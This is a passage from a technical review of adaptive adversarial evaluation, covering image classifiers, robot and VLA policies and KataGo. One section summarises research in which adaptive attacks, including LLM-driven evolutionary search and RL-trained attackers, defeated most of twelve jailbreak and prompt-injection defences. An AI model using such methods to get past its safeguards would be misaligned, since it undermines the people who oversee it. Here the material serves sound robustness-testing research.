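Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that use no randomness. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13. Combining several attacks matters because one can fail where another succeeds. On k-WTA, the attack that looks for the smallest perturbation failed on every image, but Square Attack alone reduced accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 20.4%, and the full package reduced it to 18.5%. AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that held more than 120 defended models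 according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test.

A package of attacks reports a model's accuracy under attack but usually doesn't diagnose why an attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the attack while it runs, and defines six indicators of failure, each with a remedy.

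| What the tester observes | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | Use BPDA |
| Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
| The last image fails, although an earlier one in the same run succeeded | Return the best image instead of the last |
| The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
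| The image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The third indicator exposed a programming error in the four most widely used attack libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last image they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. This error discarded successful attacks on 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-WTA. Pintor and colleagues corrected it, averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points and ran more steps, which cut k-WTA's accuracy from 67% to 9% on their 100 test images. Two indicators stayed active for some images, suggesting that a better attack could lower the accuracy further.

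They also tested six recent robust classifiers with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The attack failed against every classifier on at least two of ten images, even with no limit on the perturbation, so the published accuracies may be too high. Even if no indicator is active, a classifier may still not be robust, because the six indicators cover only known ways for gradient attacks to fail.

### Searching for a known adversarial example

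The test with a rebuilt last layer, which Zhang and colleagues used against the multi-resolution defence, comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). For each image, the tester draws random points, some well inside the permitted set and others exactly on its edge. The tester passes them through the defended network without its last layer, then trains a new last layer on the resulting features to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the original image on the rebuilt network. Otherwise the tester skips the image. The tester then runs the original attack on the rebuilt network, and Zimmermann and colleagues require it to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random points as the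 attack made queries, because if random guessing can pass the test, passing it is not evidence that the attack works.

The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Two of those eleven were still unbroken. For the first of these two, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because a bug let the network's internal normalisation change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

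The other unbroken defence relied on a detector. Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second, one that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63% respectively. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

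The test makes errors in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's own mistakes. The rebuilt network makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not detect this bug. In the other, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Conversely, four attacks that had broken their defences failed the test, so a low score does not measure how far the true accuracy lies below the reported one.

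The test's result depends on how hard the planted examples are to find. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly all of them. Almost any attack can pass if the test is made easy enough, so the comparison with random guessing is essential.

### The same mistakes with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model into harmful output, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party hijacks the model's task. The designers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of known attack prompts or with general-purpose attacks on small budgets, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most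 of the twelve. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise finds that many academic evaluations still use attacks that ignore the defence.

These results are relevant to searches for robot failures because they depended little on gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. One such method was an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that add markers or repeat the user's request, where a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A third defence used an instruction that its designers had optimised against earlier attacks. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write new attacks got past it 98% of the time. Another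 three of the twelve defences involved training the model itself on known attacks, which is close to retraining a policy on found failures.

A weak attack also makes a model look safe in the 2026 work on catastrophic overfitting and on reconstructing training data.

### Skill or a standard test

A serious drawback of adaptive attacks is that their results depend on the evaluator. An attack may fail because the defence is robust or because the evaluator lacked skill or patience, and two evaluators may well reach different numbers. Pintor and colleagues observe that even deciding whether an attack is adaptive is mostly subjective. Croce and Hein found that researchers could get their evaluations wrong even when they tried to follow the published guidelines, and concluded that the field needed a test that works without tuning. Adaptive results are also a poor way to rank defences. Nasr and colleagues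 had to follow a different procedure for each defence, and they caution that their success rates are not necessarily comparable.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that no automatic tool is enough on its own to evaluate defences. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and only partly succeeded against two of those four, which they had broken completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defences, such as those that detect and reject inputs.

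Each side is right about one of the two defences described above. Ensemble diversity had seemed robust because the attack's settings were poor, and AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD cut its accuracy to 0% without human help. With k-WTA, the defence's structure caused the problem. The standard package left accuracy at 18.5% in its test, while an attack built for the defence cut it to 0.16%. A tester cannot know beforehand which situation applies, so a standard test is a sensible minimum, but a defence that passes it still needs an adaptive attack. The evaluator's skill matters only when an attack fails, since anyone can check an adversarial example once someone has found it. Planting known examples helps in those cases because it tests whether the attack can find them, instead of relying on the evaluator's reputation.

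The time and computation that adaptive attacks require are harder to avoid. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them, and by 2019 only about one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The attack on k-WTA used 20,000 perturbations in each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations of the network per image. Few robot testers could run that many evaluations if each one were a full rollout.

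## Replaying old failures compared with searching afresh: evidence from robots

For a retrained robot policy, an adaptive test starts with a fresh search for failures. Four studies that retrained policies on failures show how much such a search can add to a test that replays old ones. Two of them, Goel and colleagues' work on plug insertion and the TaxiNet study by Fremont and colleagues, have already come up. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used small pushes and sensor errors to make a four-legged robot fall. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put printable patterns in front of the cameras of VLA models. The four teams tested their retrained policies in very different ways.

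| Study | Replay test | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes, in simulation and on a real arm | None |
| Fremont and colleagues | None, but about 4,000 new random runs | One, before the last retraining |
| Shi and colleagues, simple controller | No result given | Yes, with push directions left out of retraining |
| Shi and colleagues, stronger controller | No result given | Yes, with the same method and larger sensor errors |
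| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with the same method and budget |

### Two plugs, tested again

Goel and colleagues retrained two copies of their insertion policy, each on a different bad plug shape, and each copy then inserted its own shape in about nine out of ten simulated attempts. They also retrained another policy, which perceives the plug as a cloud of 3D points, on five bad shapes together. Its success on those shapes rose from 31.3% to 81.3%, and its success on the ordinary plug hardly changed (86% before, 87.3% after).

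These results all come from replaying old failures, and Goel and colleagues report no search for new bad shapes against any retrained policy. They also don't report how the copy retrained on one shape did with the other, although they had printed both plugs for the real arm. That test would have been the easiest way to find out whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar shape.

They conclude that bad shapes can make a policy more robust "without overfitting". Their evidence is success on the ordinary plug, which on the real arm was 85% and 95% for the two retrained copies, compared with 90% before. This shows that the copies had not forgotten the original task, but a policy that had learned to insert only one particular misshapen plug besides the ordinary one would have produced the same results. The trials on the real arm show that the simulated failures and repairs carry over to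 it, but they don't settle whether the policy overfitted, because they cover the same shapes.

A fresh search would have been practical. The original search tried ten shapes in each of ten rounds, with 128 simulated insertions per shape, or about 12,800 insertions. Searches of this kind took between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. Goel and colleagues could also have run a held-out search, because they either picked which points of the mesh could move by hand or used a vision-language model to propose them. They could have retrained on shapes from one method and searched with the other. Against the original policy, hand-picked points cut the success rate by 74% relative to the ordinary plug, and the model's points cut it by 67%.

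### New random runs and the failures left over

Fremont and colleagues began by looking for the causes of TaxiNet's failures. The original network did badly in the early morning, on clear afternoons and near where another runway crosses, about 1,450 m along. They suspected the aircraft's shadow caused the afternoon failures. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

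They then trained new networks on image sets the same size as the original set and tested them on new random runs across the whole range of positions, weather and times of day.

| Training images | Runs that met the relaxed requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Same mix, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

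The random mix removed the failures that depended on the time of day and the clouds, but the network still failed at the crossing. The original network's worst stretch ran from about 1,350 to 1,500 m, which is 7.5% of the 2,000 m where a run could start. A network that failed every time it started there, and nowhere else, would still succeed in 92.5% of random runs.

The cross-entropy search that picked out the crossing after retraining counts as a held-out search, because the training images came only from random sampling. The search also placed 5% of its probability on the first 200 m of the runway, where the network had a smaller weakness.

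For the last network in the table, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of training images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share taken in the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, the new network did worse than the previous two. Fremont and colleagues report no search for this network's failures, so its 86% measures average performance, and its worst conditions may no longer be at the crossing.

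Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network that had scored 82% and trained it for 20 more epochs with 20% more images. With extra images from the random mix, it reached 85%. With images from the conditions the cross-entropy search had selected, it stayed at 82%, and with images from the crossing alone, it fell to 73%. A test restricted to the crossing would not have shown this overall decline.

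### Attacking a walking robot again

Shi and colleagues searched for failures with a second learned policy, called the adversary, which observes the robot's state and chooses a disturbance at every time step. A scenario here is therefore a whole sequence of disturbances. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step its reward is

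r = −A + c₁ · tilt + c₂ · shaking + c₃ · excess torque,

where A is 1 as long as the robot has not failed and the constants c₁ to c₃ set the weights. Tilt runs from −1 for a standing robot to 1 for one lying down, shaking measures how fast the body rolls and pitches, and excess torque measures how far the motors exceed their limits. These three terms reward the adversary for getting closer to a failure. A further penalty keeps the disturbances smooth, since otherwise the adversary tends to jump between extremes in a way that real sensor errors do not.

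The simpler of their two controllers walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s without seeing the terrain, while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests:

- a constant push, chosen at random
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum force in random directions, at the same rate
- a random impact that lasts 0.2 seconds

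None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push and steer the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three made it fall. The controller had passed all four standard tests before any retraining, so passing them again afterwards could not have shown an improvement.

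Shi and colleagues then ran a small experiment on retraining. They allowed the adversary to push sideways in only one direction, trained it until it could make the robot fall, and retrained the controller against it. Next they trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. The robot fell again, and the new adversary mostly pushed in the direction the old one could not use.

This was a held-out search, because the new pushes lay outside the family used in retraining. Replaying the old adversary's pushes could not have found the weakness. The weakness may well have existed before retraining, so the result doesn't show that retraining moved the failures from one side to the other. But the repair on one side did not protect the other, even though a walking robot of this kind is much the same on its left and right sides.

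The stronger controller, which uses a height map of the terrain and a memory of past steps, had helped a team win a DARPA competition in underground exploration. The adversary attacking it could change the operator's speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3° and push its feet with up to 15 N. False commands and orientation errors together were enough to make the robot lose its balance, in simulation and in reality. When Shi and colleagues scaled the same orientation errors down to 2°, the attack failed. A 3° error is realistic, because the robot's own estimate was off by almost that much during an ordinary indoor walk.

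Shi and colleagues retrained this controller with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of the usual random disturbances, then trained new adversaries against it. The new adversaries failed at every reported limit on the orientation error, from 0.1° to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot. The real robot also withstood an operator pushing it during the attack. The controller's average error in following commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s, so it had not become more robust by ignoring them.

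### What one failed re-attack shows

A failed re-attack is better evidence than a replay test, because the new adversaries trained against the retrained controller. How much better depends on d, the share of existing weaknesses that the search would find. A tester who starts with some odds that a weakness remains should update them after a failed search as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − d).

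Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the policy still has a weakness. If the search would find a remaining weakness 90% of the time, one search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If retraining has reduced the detection rate, d, to 30%, the chance falls only to about 41%.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues show how easily a learned adversary can miss a real weakness. Before retraining, they attacked the stronger controller with false commands, orientation errors and pushes, alone and in every combination. Each type of attack failed alone, but every pair succeeded, as did all three together. The controller would have looked safe to a tester who searched only with orientation errors, even though those errors could bring it down when combined with false commands.

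The other comparison changed the adversary's reward.

| Reward | Training iterations until convergence | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking controller's own reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty while the robot stays up | 280 | No |
| No terms for tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No term for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

Although negating the controller's reward makes the two policies exact opponents, it rewards the adversary more for making the robot walk badly than for knocking it over. This is because most of the controller's reward concerns things like keeping to the commanded speed, and the reward is zero after a fall. All five searches converged, including the two that never found a fall. Two of the successful rewards needed almost three times as many iterations as the full reward, so a tester who had stopped at 300 iterations might have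 recorded them as failures too.

Each training run also tends to settle on a single strategy. By changing the weights in the reward, Shi and colleagues obtained adversaries that made the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor instead of falling. They mention that different random seeds can also add variety, and they acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. One failed re-attack is therefore evidence mainly about the strategy the adversary was likely to learn.

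Some evidence for the stronger controller does not depend on the adversary. When people disturbed the robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one stayed up. Together with the failed re-attack, this makes it likely that retraining repaired the weakness the old adversary had used. It is much weaker evidence that no other combination of commands, sensor errors and pushes would make the retrained controller fail.

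In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained adversaries that were given the current limit on the pushing force, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. A controller trained with random pushes withstood more force than one trained without them. After retraining against an adversary, it withstood even more, including when a newly trained adversary attacked it. This experiment is easier to interpret because the retrained robot still falls at high forces, so the tester knows that the search still works. The lowest force that brings the robot down is an upper limit on the smallest harmful push, since a better adversary might need less.

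Shi and colleagues could have done the same for the stronger controller by raising the orientation error beyond 5° until the robot fell. They stopped at 5° because they judged larger errors unrealistic. That limit is sensible for deciding which failures matter, but a tester can exceed it just to check that the adversary can still cause one. The advice to raise the perturbation bound until a classifier fails has the same purpose.

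### Old and new patches on VLA models

The VLA study by Zhang and colleagues is the only one of the four that gives results from both a replay test and a fresh search for the same retrained policies. Its attack uses adversarial patches, small printable patterns that an attacker places in a camera's view.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces both the attack and the retraining method. The embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) targets the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of features. EDPA optimises a patch to change those features as much as possible and to disrupt their match with the features of the instruction. The attacker needs access to the encoders but not to the rest of the model.

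To defend a model, Xu and colleagues retrain its visual encoder E to minimise

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²,

averaged over the training images. Here E₀ is the original encoder, v is an image without a patch and v ⊕ δ is the same image with patch δ. The left term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were, and the right term pulls the features of patched images towards them. Training uses every intermediate patch that the attack produces, and the attack restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder meets many different patches.

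Zhang and colleagues applied this method to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model that uses one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. They ran 500 rollouts per condition on two sets of simulated tasks, Goal and Long (the longer tasks). For the replay test, they used patches optimised against the original model. They suspected that some of the improvement might occur only because those patches no longer matched the model, so they repeated the attack on the retrained model, using the same 50,000 steps.

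| Success rate | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, patches | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Retrained model, no patches | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Retrained model, old patches | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| Retrained model, re-optimised patches | 85.4% | 43.8% |

On Goal, the success rate in the replay test was almost the same with the old patches as with none, which suggested that patches had become harmless. Re-optimising them raised the failure rate nearly fourfold in both sets of tasks, from 3.8% to 14.6% on Goal and from 14.8% to 56.2% on Long. Even so, much of the improvement from retraining remained. Retraining had raised success under the old patches by 74 percentage points on Goal, and 63 of those points remained under the re-optimised patches. On Long, 34 of 75 remained. Most of the classifier defences that researchers re-examined in 2018 and 2020 fared far worse under adaptive attacks.

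All the defences in this comparison lost far more on Long (between 33 and 41 points) than on Goal (between 11 and 15). The reason is unclear, but longer tasks may give a patch more chances to cause an error that the robot cannot recover from.

One of the other defences needs no adversarial training on the target tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the changes that retraining had made to the encoder's weights on two other sets of tasks, averaged and rescaled them, and added them to the encoder for Goal or Long. On Long, this transferred defence scored 79.4% under the old patches, against 85.2% for direct retraining. Under re-optimised patches it scored 46.6% against 43.8%, a difference too small to show that either is better. A developer who looked only at the replay test would have concluded that direct retraining was clearly better.

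The results under re-optimised patches are upper limits on the model's performance against the worst patches. Zhang and colleagues optimised the patch for each camera separately before showing both together, so a joint attack might do more damage. EDPA also optimises patches to change the encoder's features, rather than directly to make the robot fail.

In another of their experiments, a different attack did far more damage. The experiment used plain OpenVLA, an earlier model with a single camera. After retraining against EDPA, this model succeeded in 60.4% of rollouts on Goal and 27.6% on Long under EDPA patches. Under attention-guided semantic disruption (AGSD), an attack that targets the model's attention, it succeeded in only 2.8% and 1.0%. Without retraining, both attacks reduced success to zero.

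Zhang and colleagues optimised patches against the original model unless they state otherwise, and they do not describe the AGSD patches as adaptive. If the AGSD patches were also optimised against the original model, they defeated the retrained model without anyone having searched against it. A true held-out search would probably have done at least as much damage. Because the models differ, the result doesn't show how well OpenVLA-OFT would have performed under AGSD, but it suggests that the 85.4% on Goal reflects protection against only one kind of patch.

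Another training method, structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), held up against both attacks. OpenVLA retrained with SARF succeeded in 74.6% of Goal rollouts under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD. On Long, it succeeded in 46.0% under EDPA and 43.2% under AGSD. SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, so the EDPA results are the more independent test of SARF.

Xu and colleagues' results also show that retraining can change which attack is strongest. They tested OpenVLA with EDPA and with UADA, an attack that pushes the model's actions as far as possible from the correct ones.

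| Failure rate | EDPA before | EDPA after | UADA before | UADA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100.0% | 39.4% | 98.9% | 65.4% |
| Object | 100.0% | 58.6% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| Goal | 100.0% | 73.9% | 98.6% | 91.6% |
| Long | 100.0% | 91.2% | 99.6% | 97.4% |

Before retraining, EDPA was the stronger attack on all four sets of tasks. Afterwards, UADA was at least as strong on every set and clearly stronger on three. A tester who picked the best attack on the original model and kept using it would have overestimated the improvement. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they re-optimised the EDPA patches against the retrained encoder, so the EDPA failure rates after retraining may be too low.

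Zhang and colleagues also tested printed EDPA patches on a real arm controlled by another VLA model, π₀, on four tasks with 100 trials per task in each condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one, and direct retraining raised success with a patch to 48.5%. They do not mention re-optimising the printed patches, so this is best read as a replay test. An attacker who made new patches for the retrained model could well push success below 48.5%.

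### Adaptive tests of other VLA defences

In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) retrain the visual encoder to keep the model's attention on the gripper and the object when a patch is in view. OpenVLA's failure rate under attack fell from 100.0% to 25.9% in simulation, and average success rose from 23.0% to 67.4% across 2,000 trials with real robots. Their threat model assumes an adaptive attacker with white-box access to the policy and, where applicable, the defence. But these figures can be compared with the 85.4% and 43.8% above only if the patches used were optimised against the retrained model.

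*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the robot's joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the image, and compares this with where the model's visual features seem to place it. If the two positions differ too much, the defence hides suspicious parts of the image from the encoder. On one set of tasks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under the UADA patch attack from 0% to 69%, compared with 79% without a patch. On a real arm, success under a patch rose from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials.

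They also built attacks against the defence itself. One version of UADA included the detector's mismatch score D in its objective, so that the attacker in effect maximises

(change in the robot's actions) − λ · D.

With a small weight λ, the patch remained harmful but the detector caught it. A large λ let the patch escape detection but reduced its harm to about that of random noise. A second version, which penalised changes to the robot's visual features, had the same trade-off.

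This adaptive test is narrow. Both versions modify the same attack, and Wang and colleagues ran them on one model and one set of tasks. A weighted sum may also be a poor objective for fooling a policy and a detector together. Tramèr and colleagues broke a classifier protected by detectors by replacing an attack objective that the classifier's designers had already adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss attacks that disguise the objects in a task without changing the robot's appearance.

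*CertVLA* (2026) takes a route that does not depend on an attacker's skill. It covers different parts of the camera image with square masks and checks whether the policy's actions remain consistent. At least one mask must hide the patch completely, wherever the patch is. Let P be the side of the patch, M the side of a mask and s the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks, all in pixels. Along one side of the image, a patch can begin at most s − 1 pixels after the start of the nearest mask before it. It therefore fits inside that mask if (s − 1) + P ≤ M, or

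P ≤ M − s + 1.

For a patch 38 pixels wide and masks 10 pixels apart, each mask must be at least 47 pixels wide.

*CertVLA* reports two success rates. A run counts as a defence success if the robot completes its task, and as a certified success only if every action also passes the consistency check. The difference between the rates is the share of runs in which the robot succeeded but the method could not certify the result. Both rates fall as the patch grows. They also fall as the masks grow, because larger masks hide more of what the robot needs to see. The repeated masking requires several passes through the model for each decision, which Wang and colleagues consider a substantial amount of extra computation.

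## What happens when attack and retraining are repeated

If a new search still finds failures after retraining, the developer can retrain on those too and search again, hoping that the failures eventually run out. The retrained quadruped withstood the new attack, but earlier work with simulated humanoid robots had a different outcome.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between two simulated robots. In one, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each observes the positions of the other's joints. The runner had already trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

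The new blocker won 87% of games, compared with 48% for an ordinary blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without any contact. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the pose had worked by changing what the runner observed. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so an unusual opponent alone was not enough to make the runner fail.

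Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against an ordinary one, while a runner retrained against both lost 57% of games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against each retrained runner. These blockers won at least as often as the first had before retraining, by lying flat and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed before retraining, but the first search had found a different one.

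Gleave and colleagues find the change of strategy encouraging because the new blockers needed physical contact to win and could no longer do so by confusing the runner. They suggest that repeated retraining might protect against a range of opponents, but they tried only one re-attack on each retrained runner, in one game.

### Nine rounds of Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports nine rounds of attacking and retraining KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits.

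In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. A human in KataGo's position would capture the small group first.

In each round, Tseng and colleagues retrained the defender on games, 18% of them against the latest attacker and 82% against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the next attacker against it, starting from the previous attacker. The attackers could query the defender's network but used no gradients from it, so gradient masking did not affect the attacks. The table gives the compute used in each round, in days on one V100 graphics processor.

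| Round | Retraining the defender (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most visits the defender used while the attacker trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, at 256 visits. But the ninth attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's training compute, still beat the ninth defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers captured rings, and they differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person who knew how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly know how to beat them all. But the defender's training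 carried over poorly from one variant to the next, so nine rounds did not eliminate even this one type of failure.

Tseng and colleagues also ran what amounts to a held-out search by training a separate attacker against the ninth defender. This attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet capture rings, and it never met the first eight defenders. Its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. It won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given the defender some protection when it searched deeply. The rounds had also made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go, since the original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

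KataGo's developer had meanwhile gone through a similar cycle. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions typical of the ring attack. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new ring attacker that beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen to 3% and 0% respectively. Another new ring attacker then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

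That network is the latest KataGo version they attacked, and the developer began releasing larger ones the same month. Changing the architecture has not solved the problem so far. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, and a new ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines a transformer with the convolutional layers KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

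### Testing every attacker on every defender

Tseng and colleagues also played every attacker against every defender. Let F(i, j) be the share of games that attacker j wins against defender i, where attacker j trained against defender j. The resulting matrix covers three kinds of test:

- If j < i, the defender faces an attacker from an earlier round, as in a replay test.
- If j = i, it faces the attacker that trained against it, as in a fresh search.
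- If j > i, it faces an attacker from a later round, which may reveal a weakness that its own attacker missed.

With 16 or more visits, the defenders usually beat all the earlier attackers. Their training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. The attackers usually beat the defender they had trained against and all the earlier defenders.

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers were exceptions that did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defender was robust. But the ninth attacker beat all nine defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three unsuccessful attackers got stuck in local minima, refining the first strategy that worked a little. The sixth and eighth had also trained for less than a third as long as the ninth. This explanation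 is a guess, and they accept that attacks on those three defenders may have been harder to find.

Other attackers' progress was just as hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. An attacker that started from KataGo's own network had made no progress after 50 million training steps, the last point that Tseng and colleagues reported. A search that has stopped improving may therefore still be far from the best attack.

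A robot developer can fill in much of such a matrix with little effort by replaying later failures on earlier policies. Suppose the round-three search finds nothing, but the round-three policy also fails in a case found in round four. The round-three search must have missed that case. If only the newer policy fails, retraining may have introduced the failure.

Failures found for one retrained policy may also be worth trying on another. The ninth attacker won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. However, a ring attacker trained against that network won only 5% of games against the ninth defender, so a low success rate for an attack trained against a different policy is weak evidence of robustness.

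### How much an attack costs

A win rate leaves out how much effort the attack took. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a successful attacker:

R(π) = min { cost(T) : an attacker trained by method T beats π in at least a share q of games }.

The attacker may use no more computation per move than π does. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R(π).

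The figure of 26% for the ninth attacker also depends on which compute the evaluator counts. The defender's total was 28,296 GPU-days. About 21,700 of these went into the original KataGo network, about 6,300 into the attackers used for retraining, and 282 into the retraining itself. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, far less than building KataGo but 18 times as much as retraining the defenders. Tseng and colleagues consider the compute needed to train attackers the main obstacle to running more rounds, and recommend looking for ways to train varied attackers with less compute.

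In Go, R(π) at a 50% win rate is at most the resources used to train the defender, because a copy of the defender wins half of its games against the original. This limit doesn't apply to a robot falling over in a simulator, because it has no opponent. Its developer could instead count the rollouts needed to find the first failure in each round. A rising count could mean that the policy has become more robust, but it could again reflect a weaker search.

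### When the loop must end

If attack and retraining are repeated until the search finds no failures, the final policy is correct, provided the search never misses a failure. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether such a loop ever stops. It distinguishes a verifier, which always finds a counterexample if one exists, from a falsifier, which may miss it.

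Their specifications concern a network's outputs for a set X of inputs, not a robot's behaviour over a whole run. Let m(w, x) be the margin by which a network with weights w meets its specification on input x, so that a negative margin is a failure. After n counterexamples, the loop computes

wₙ = arg min C(w), subject to m(w, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n,

xₙ₊₁ = arg min m(wₙ, x) over all x in X,

where C measures the loss of ordinary performance. The developer repairs every counterexample found so far at the lowest cost to performance, and the verifier then finds the worst remaining input. The loop ends when even that input has a margin of at least zero.

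For a linear model with a linear specification, the loop always ends, because the worst input lies at one of the finitely many corners of X and the repaired model already meets the specification at every corner found before. A similar argument covers single neurons. In a full neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere in X and can move when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may run forever if X is unbounded, but leave the question open for bounded sets, which most practical specifications use.

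The loop may also run forever if the verifier returns just any counterexample instead of the worst one. In their example, the model's output is w − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the developer wants w to be as close to zero as possible. The correct answer is w = 1. Suppose w starts at 0 and the verifier returns

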